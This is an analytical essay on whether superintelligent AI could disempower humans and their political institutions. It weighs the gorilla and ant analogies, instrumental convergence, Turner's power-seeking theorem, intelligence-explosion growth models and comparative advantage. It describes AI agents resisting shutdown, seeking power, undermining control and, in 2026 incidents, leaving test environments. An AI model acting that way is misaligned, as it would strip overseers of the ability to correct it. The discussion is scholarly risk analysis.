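# Superintelligence as a threat to political order: the argument that humans could be overshadowed by a far more capable intelligence

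## The argument in outline

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI), usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many writers, some of them well before Bostrom, have argued that if such machines come to exist, people and their governments will lose the power to decide their own future. They usually compare the relationship between humans and these machines to that of gorillas or ants with humans, the Aztecs and Incas with the Spanish, or, on a kinder view, pets with their owners.

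### Basic terms

Most forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come before superintelligence. AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, though people use the term loosely, and Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has slipped. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets AGI lower, at the level of the median human. It defines a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would do this on virtually any task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify because it can only play Go.

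Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. It is hard partly because developers build modern systems by training large networks on examples and rewards, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. What a network learns can differ from what they meant to teach it.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that shape their world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. The document also describes a version in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

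An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. If better AI also speeds up AI research, that rate rises with capability. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in theory it reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that real processes meet obstacles long before then, and sceptics such as Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubt that AI research will accelerate in this way.

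### AI in December 2026

As of December 2026, no AI system is superintelligent across all fields, but the best ones have done things that no human had managed. On 8 September OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent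 mathematicians had verified it by the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, gives a central estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at the company now advance about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mostly because AI does the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for their modest definition of AGI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating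 AI research right now*, gets superintelligence within a year from a naive extrapolation of METR's findings.

### What political structures do

Political structures are the institutions, such as states, laws, courts, elections and armies, through which people make and enforce binding collective decisions and replace their rulers. They have four main functions, and in each one people have always been able to assume that humans are the most capable agents.

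The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate violence within a territory. The monopoly holds because police and soldiers can overpower or outwit whoever challenges them, and every challenger so far, whether a gang, a militia or a foreign army, has been a human organisation with human limits. Revenue likewise depends on people, because a government taxes what they earn and trade. It needs a population that works and officials who understand the economy well enough to find the money.

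Lawmaking depends on understanding. Legislators have to foresee roughly what a rule will do, and courts have to recognize when someone has broken it. Regulators often know less than the firms they regulate, but they can hire people who know as much. Elections, impeachments and revolts can remove rulers because no ruler governs alone. Rulers need officers, clerks and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse. Elections also depend on voters seeing through at least some of what their rulers tell them.

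Clever individuals do not threaten this arrangement, since every state has contained people far brighter than its ministers. Large companies outperform any single official who deals with them, but they consist of people, who can resign, testify or go to prison. Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against groups, which matters because a machine that could beat any one person might still lose to a well-run ministry. If it could beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts, no human organisation would equal it, and a government could not hire anyone able to check its work, though another machine might be able to.

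### Five steps

The argument, stripped of its comparisons, goes like this:

1. Machines come to far exceed humans in virtually all kinds of thinking that matter.
2. Their capability turns into power: over money, weapons, information and what people do.
3. The machines' goals differ from human goals, or leave humans out of account.
4. Humans cannot correct this afterwards.
5. Human institutions therefore lose their hold.

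The first four are premises and the last is the conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one link in a chain of this sort does not automatically support the rest. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give all four together only about 41 per cent. (That is not a ceiling on the conclusion, which could also come true by another route.)

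The case for step 1 rests on the advantages digital systems have over brains and on the rapid growth of computing power. People can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and pool the experience of many copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times, spending on hardware rises about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Together these give roughly tenfold growth a year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade if the trends last, which they may not. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation set limits for any mind.

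The comparisons with gorillas, ants, conquered peoples and pets all assume step 1. Two other cases concern whether people will let that step happen: the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction of a war over whether to build superintelligence, and the current call to prohibit it.

Step 2 is less obvious than it sounds, because a system may excel at mathematics or software and still have almost no influence beyond the people using it. Besides capability, Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider how freely a system acts without approval, what it can reach (tools, accounts, machinery), how long it keeps running, and how well it plans against opposition. They do not require all of these, since a system with little freedom of its own could still help a dangerous user. The gorilla comparison bears most directly on this step, because people commonly attribute humans' rule over gorillas to intelligence.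 So does the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred newcomers took over societies of millions.

Step 3 could hold even if the machines hate no one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent with almost any goal may find resources and freedom from interference useful, and people could simply be in the way. The comparison with ants illustrates this indifference. The comparison with pets illustrates what could happen if step 3 is false. An owner may be fond of a pet and look after it well, but the pet still decides very little.

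Step 4 is about whether mistakes stay fixable. Sienicki and Sienicki write the worry as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand, as they say themselves. Nor does a widening gap prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had room to spare. Better evidence would come from conduct. According to the Singapore Consensus, today's systems do use what limited ability they have to undermine control in certain scenarios, which is evidence about component abilities and falls short of showing that they could escape control altogether.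 The incidents of 2026, when AI agents left their test environments, bear on step 4 more than on any other.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. Writers often imply that the first leads to the second without explaining how. The link may lie in the four jobs of the state. If machines can defeat the police, earn most of the income, outthink the courts and tell voters whatever persuades them, then parliaments may keep meeting but decide very little. Each of these is a separate claim, however. If a system escaped its developers but could do none of these things, the accident would be serious, but humans would still run the world.

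Two of the political predictions reach step 5 without needing all the other steps. In gradual disempowerment, machines do the work and the fighting, so governments no longer need their citizens. No machine has to rebel. In the second, one state or company keeps its machines obedient and uses them to rule everyone else. Step 4 is then false for the few people in charge, but most of humanity still loses its say.

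People who study AI disagree about which steps of the argument hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, while granting that many experts hedge between them. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, so it rejects step 1 or step 2. The "dominance" camp accepts both steps and expects whoever builds superintelligence first to keep it under control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined. The "extinction" camp largely agrees with the dominance camp about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expects humanity to lose control of it.

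### Extinction, disempowerment and dependence

"Losing our hold" could mean several things, and Sienicki and Sienicki define three. Human extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people might still be numerous and rich. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity can never restore the capacities that a viable civilisation needs, although humans may survive.

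The Sienickis say that dependence, temporary delegation and finite interruptions of control fall short of disempowerment. A country that lets AI systems run its power grid and draft its budget depends on them. But it is not disempowered as long as people can change the systems' goals, replace the systems, and revise the arrangement through institutions that still work, even if nobody supervises every decision.

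The Sienickis also distinguish how much influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, and one can be high while the other is low. France under German occupation in 1942 had little influence over its own affairs but regained it within a few years. A comfortable society could have plenty of influence today but a poor chance of keeping it.

Permanence is by far the hardest part to establish. A failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why no realistic way of regaining power would work. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain how the survivors would die, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so the destruction of every government would not by itself kill everyone. Most of the political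 comparisons support only the weaker claim of disempowerment, since gorillas and pets are still alive, and the Aztecs and Incas lost their states but have millions of living descendants.

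## Humans as gorillas: does greater intelligence bring rule?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, attributes this to humans' cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. Bostrom argues that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

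The comparison is about dependence, which can turn out well or badly. Conservationists' counts of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 by the late 2010s, largely because people had decided to protect them. The gorillas had no part in that decision and cannot appeal if a later government reverses it. A human government that depended on superintelligent machines in this way would govern within limits that the machines set and could change.

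Bostrom points out one large difference between the two cases. Gorillas did not design humans, but humans will act first by choosing how to build the machines, or whether to build them at all.

### From Turing to the "second species"

The worry is older than electronic computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), opponents of machinery warn that people will end up at least as far below their machines as animals are below people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. *Human Compatible* recounts that Turing expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control. The machines would not die, he added, and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. In a radio talk the same year, Turing said that even if people could switch off the power at strategic moments, they should feel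 greatly humbled as a species.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machine intelligence could grow far beyond human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

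The AI researcher Richard Ngo set the reasoning out as premises in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), under the name of the "second species" argument:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, so that they aim at outcomes people would not want.
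4. Such systems would therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo's second premise is easy to miss in the gorilla comparison because humans obviously have goals, while a machine might not. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a system could not play chess, direct air traffic and manage someone's finances without wanting anything, as most technology does. Companies now build agents that work for hours with little supervision, so the autonomy in the premise is no longer hypothetical. But an agent can spend a day repairing software without having large-scale goals, such as controlling who governs a country.

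### Instrumental convergence

The usual answer is that an agent can have a reason to seek power even if it doesn't care about governing. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

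An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π will calculate more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It would calculate fewer if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect its current one. Better algorithms and more computers would help, which gives it a reason to improve itself and gather resources. People own the computers and might want them back, or might switch the agent off, so it has a reason to put itself beyond their reach. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to have these reasons, and it would have much the same ones if its goal were to make paperclips or cure cancer.

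The weak point in the argument is the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seek power". Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him with many projects, but he is not going to spend his life trying to get it, because the pursuit would require sacrifices and might fail. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop on the way to develop new technology.

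Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent can seek some power without seeking nearly enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that power-seeking AI would lead to catastrophe therefore has to show that AI agents would care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

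Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then asking which choices would be rational for it more often than chance. Such an agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, though any of these might keep more options open in a particular decision.

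### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. They model an agent in a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

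POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward it gets for starting there, and E averages over the many reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever one's goals turn out to be. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect ½ per step, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect ⅔, because it picks the better one.

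Their main example is a small environment in which the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. It can stay indefinitely in four states: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, and assign any set of distinct rewards to the states in every possible order. Shutdown has the highest reward of these four states in a quarter of the assignments, so the optimal policy avoids it in at least three-quarters of them. Turner and colleagues proved a general bound of one half, and a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised it to three-quarters for this example. In a game such as Pac-Man, where staying alive allows thousands of possible futures, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million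 would favour dying at once.

The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments with certain symmetries, where the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe the full state of their environment. Turner and colleagues expect the conclusions to generalise, and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. They also suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture, and they concede that they do not formally understand when power-seeking, as they define it, disempowers anyone else.

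"Most" also means most ways of shuffling the rewards, all counted equally, but developers do not choose goals by shuffling. Thorstad gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the street. If we swapped the values he puts on helping and robbing her, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he was nearly a robber. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep but never leave. By the theorem, most shuffles would then lead the agent to enter Dreamland, so either the danger has an easy fix, or clever agents would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown and we learn little about them by counting states.

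This is a good reply to anyone who reads the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still supports the more modest claim that we should not expect an agent to accept shutdown by luck, so training has to produce that acceptance. Thorstad is fairly confident that it can, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused, when asked, to infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, and the Singapore Consensus found that current systems do undermine control in certain scenarios.

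In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between these. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it often predicts little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If an agent's goal is to get milk, a bid for power that would probably fail is a poor way to get it, but a bid that would almost certainly succeed is harder to rule out. The argument that machines would seek to rule therefore depends partly on how likely they would be to succeed.

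### From intelligence to power

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. Since people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, he reasons, they face the problem of retaining power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Russell uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

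Human history only partly supports the first of these claims. People with brains roughly like ours lived for some 200,000 years before agriculture, and for nearly all of that time they were few and ruled little. Bostrom himself attributes human dominance to more than brains alone. Human brains allowed people to think abstractly, talk and pass knowledge down the generations. After people adopted agriculture, populations grew denser, more people had more ideas, the ideas spread faster, and some individuals could specialise. Even a very bright human alone in a forest does not govern the gorillas there, because humans govern them as a species, through guns, roads, money and park authorities that no single person could have invented.

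The programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski complained in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when much of it lies in culture and civilisation. He also doubted that greater intelligence is enough to control even animals. Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into its carrier, and in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to subdue the emus of Western Australia. In politics, too, physicists advise presidents but seldom become president, and people win office through loyalty, money, luck and stamina as much as through cleverness.

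The best reply is that AI systems could have culture, numbers and cooperation too. Developers already train them on a large part of what humanity has written, so they begin with much of the culture that humans took millennia to accumulate. Unlike a brilliant physicist, a brilliant model can be copied, and a company can set the copies to work together, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Ngo counts replication and cultural learning among the main routes to superintelligence, and Turing had already remarked that machines could sharpen each other's wits. So if these advantages explain human rule over gorillas, a large population of capable AI systems looks more threatening than a single isolated genius.

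Copies of a model would not automatically cooperate, though. Two copies may work for rival firms, and if each wants success for itself, their identical programs don't give them a shared goal. They would also need chips and electricity, which people own and guard. And the failure of clever people to rule shows that power depends on controlling offices, budgets and armed men who obey orders. Differences among humans are small beside the gap in Bostrom's definition, so this is poor evidence that a superintelligence would fail, but the machines would still have to acquire those things by persuasion, payment or theft, or because people handed them over. The Spanish conquests are the usual example of a small group gaining power in such ways.

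Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects to ranking gorillas, humans and machines on a single ladder of intelligence. He argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is many abilities rather than one quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Russell agrees that there is no single ladder. He writes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program, so there will be no single moment when AI exceeds human intelligence. But he also expects that by the time AI is competent in every branch of thought, it will already be far ahead of people in many of them.

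Russell's conclusion seems right. Humans rule gorillas because they are better at what matters for rule, even though they are worse at other things, such as climbing. A state would therefore need to watch a handful of abilities (breaking into computers, persuading people, designing weapons and planning against opposition). A system could become superhuman at several of these while remaining poor at much else.

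### Would the gap open suddenly?

It took millions of years for humans to pull away from the other apes. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, machines could pull away from humans in a very short time, and governments could do little once they noticed. The standard model of this has one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is AI capability, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. The outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes two years.

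| r | Years taken by successive doublings | Years to reach 16 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 30 |
| ½ | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 1, ½, ¼ | 3.75 |

When r is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, it is hyperbolic. When r is 2, for example, the doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the equation gives infinite capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses this example, which goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. People who use such models claim only that the curve fits for a while.

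In an economic model that Ord takes from recent work on AI research, A is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research labour. With the supply of computers fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and progress fades.

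Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks growth is much more likely to fade. Ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued only because companies spent far more on research. Bottlenecks also slow growth. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth alone, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits constrain growth further, and Thorstad thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. He gives the example of a 1960 model, made when world population growth had been accelerating for decades, that projected an infinite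 number of people by 2026.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is particularly effective. Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further gains. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, r is 1. Bostrom gets explosive growth by also assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which makes r equal to 2. Intelligence then rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom bases the assumption of falling difficulty on past improvement at roughly constant effort, but the semiconductor figures show that effort was far from constant.

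Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. But as Ord points out, those ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Nobody has shown whether rating points or odds better measure intelligence.

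Ord has a different reason for doubting the most extreme scenarios. AI improves in steps, and he calls the time between one system and the successor it helps to build the generation time. Finitely many steps cannot add up to infinity, however large they are, so a true singularity would need generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero. The time needed for training runs and for building chip factories makes that very unlikely. Growth could still speed up dramatically for a while. If each generation is 50 per cent better than the last and takes a year, capability grows 1.5 times a year. If the generation time falls to three months, capability grows about fivefold a year. If the generation time can fall no further, growth then stays at that rate until it reaches some other limit.

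On this picture, rising growth rates do not prove that an explosion is under way. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and kept to that pattern, it would still not reach infinity in finite time. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly warns that gains over a few generations need not continue, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that the feedback has begun, but we can infer little from it about where the feedback will end.

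Ord and Thorstad disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect self-improvement to have limits. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that it would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he found the possibility credible. Thorstad argues that without an explosion it is harder to explain how one system could overpower everyone else, because rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. That is true if progress is slow compared with how fast institutions act. But Ord notes that even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only research into each year. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and with a tenfold speed-up the technology would advance by some thirty years in that time.

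## Humans as ants: indifference, and whether there would be anything to trade

Writers who expect machines to be indifferent to humanity usually compare people to ants rather than gorillas, because gorillas have human admirers who count them and pay to protect them, while ants have very few. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version in October 2015, while answering questions on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher had complained about students who expected AI to behave like the Terminator, and Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will drown them if their anthill is where the reservoir will be. In another answer, he traced the conflict to Omohundro's point about AI acquiring resources, some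 of which would be ours.

Max Tegmark, also a physicist, told the same story that month in the Scientific American interview *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He first asked whether the interviewer would stamp on an ant on the pavement for fun, and the interviewer said no. In his version of the story, the manager discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and knowingly drowns the ants. Tegmark says this happens because the manager's goals weren't aligned with the ants' goals and the manager was more powerful.

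The story shows how a powerful agent can do great harm without hating anyone. The teacher had pointed out that software has no motives and no evil morality, but the manager has no evil motives either, and the ants still drown. The story shows only that such harm is possible. To think it likely for humanity, one has to accept several assumptions that Hawking and Tegmark build into the scene.

One of these is that the goals conflict. Most anthills, unlike this one, are not in the valley. Entomologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants in the world, so ants in general have flourished under human indifference, and comparing humanity to all of them would be almost reassuring. For the threat to reach all of humanity, the machines' goals would have to require nearly the whole Earth.

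The ants also can't bargain. They can't petition against the dam, offer the manager anything to move it, or threaten the turbines, and nobody does these things for them. People have sometimes intervened for other small animals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court blocked the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because its reservoir would have destroyed the habitat of a small fish, the snail darter. The fish had a case only because some people had passed a law to protect endangered species and others went to court to enforce it. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and the Tennessee Valley Authority flooded the valley in 1979.

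Writers were still using the comparison in 2026. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, thinks it wise to assume that a superintelligence would have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders, although the essay mainly targets the super-rich. Hugo de Garis prefers to compare people to mosquitoes. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, is impatient with such comparisons and wants speakers to explain which properties they are carrying over from the animal case, and how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who may resist it. He is writing about gorillas, but the first demand applies even more to comparisons with ants, which differ from people not only in intelligence but also because they are tiny, can't speak to us, and did not build the dam.

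### What follows for politics

Ants' inability to bargain matters more for politics than their stupidity. States sign treaties with parties that can help or hurt them. English kings called parliaments because they needed taxes, and workers won the vote partly because they could strike or revolt. A party that has nothing to offer and can't threaten anyone can expect no treaties, enforceable rights, or representation.

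In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that people would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures could own only what their masters allowed.

Human law protects babies and some animals, even though they can neither trade nor make threats, because people who care about them wrote those laws and enforce them. If the most powerful agents were indifferent machines, people would need to have something the machines wanted to get similar protection.

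### Would ants be worth paying?

A common retort to the idea that advanced AI might trade with humanity is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, asks why we don't. The retort implies that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could mostly offer us their work, which we couldn't get by force. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, dig a tunnel for a pipe, or drive other insects off crops. They could also leave our kitchens, which would save us the trouble of killing them.

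The ants' wages would be low. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. Grace raises this to $5, because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat and might want more. To estimate how much work the money would buy, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small Australian marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, since a bread roll weighs about 50 grams. So a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These are guesses, but even at five times the price, a day of ant cleaning would cost less than an hour of human cleaning.

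Grace argues that nobody hires ants because nobody can communicate with them. People can't explain a task to ants or tell them they would be paid for it. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even very limited communication would let both sides gain. For example, people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house at once.

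Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails on this point because AI systems can talk to us. She doubts that a useful bargain would require us to understand a superintelligence's most difficult concepts, even if it had thoughts we could never grasp.

I find this convincing about ants but less comforting about people than it sounds.

The simplest bargain humans could offer ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". Ants that understood it would be better off, but they would be accepting an eviction on terms they had no part in setting. European colonists struck many such bargains with people they could talk to. Being able to communicate also doesn't make promises binding. If a householder promises the ants honey for moving out, and can withhold it once they have left, the ants can rely on the promise only if they can punish the householder for breaking it or the householder has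 a reason to want their cooperation again.

Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems will probably one day do everything that people do. Humans would then be less useful to the machines than talking ants would be to us. She points out that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful in a range of niches for a while. That fits 2026 fairly well, since AI systems prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but people still lay pipes.

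### Comparative advantage and subsistence

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, well known in economics, suggests that people could sell their work even to machines that did everything better. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, explains the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) but argues that it will not save us. He illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

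| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Buns forgone for each hot dog | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Both countries gain if a hot dog trades for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns. Suppose Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours, and after the trade each has 30 of both. Compared with making all 30 of each itself, Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

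Sylvania would still gain from trade if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both tasks, because Freedonia would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog. Comparative advantage therefore sounds reassuring about superintelligence, but the gain depends on the Sylvanians surviving and keeping their land and ovens.

Suppose instead that a person needs 100 units of energy a day for food and warmth, and can get them only by working for a machine. The machine could do the person's daily work itself with 10 units, so it will give at most 10 in exchange. If it gives 8, it saves 2 units and the person gets 8 they would not otherwise have had. Both gain from the trade, but the person still starves because 8 units a day is too little to live on.

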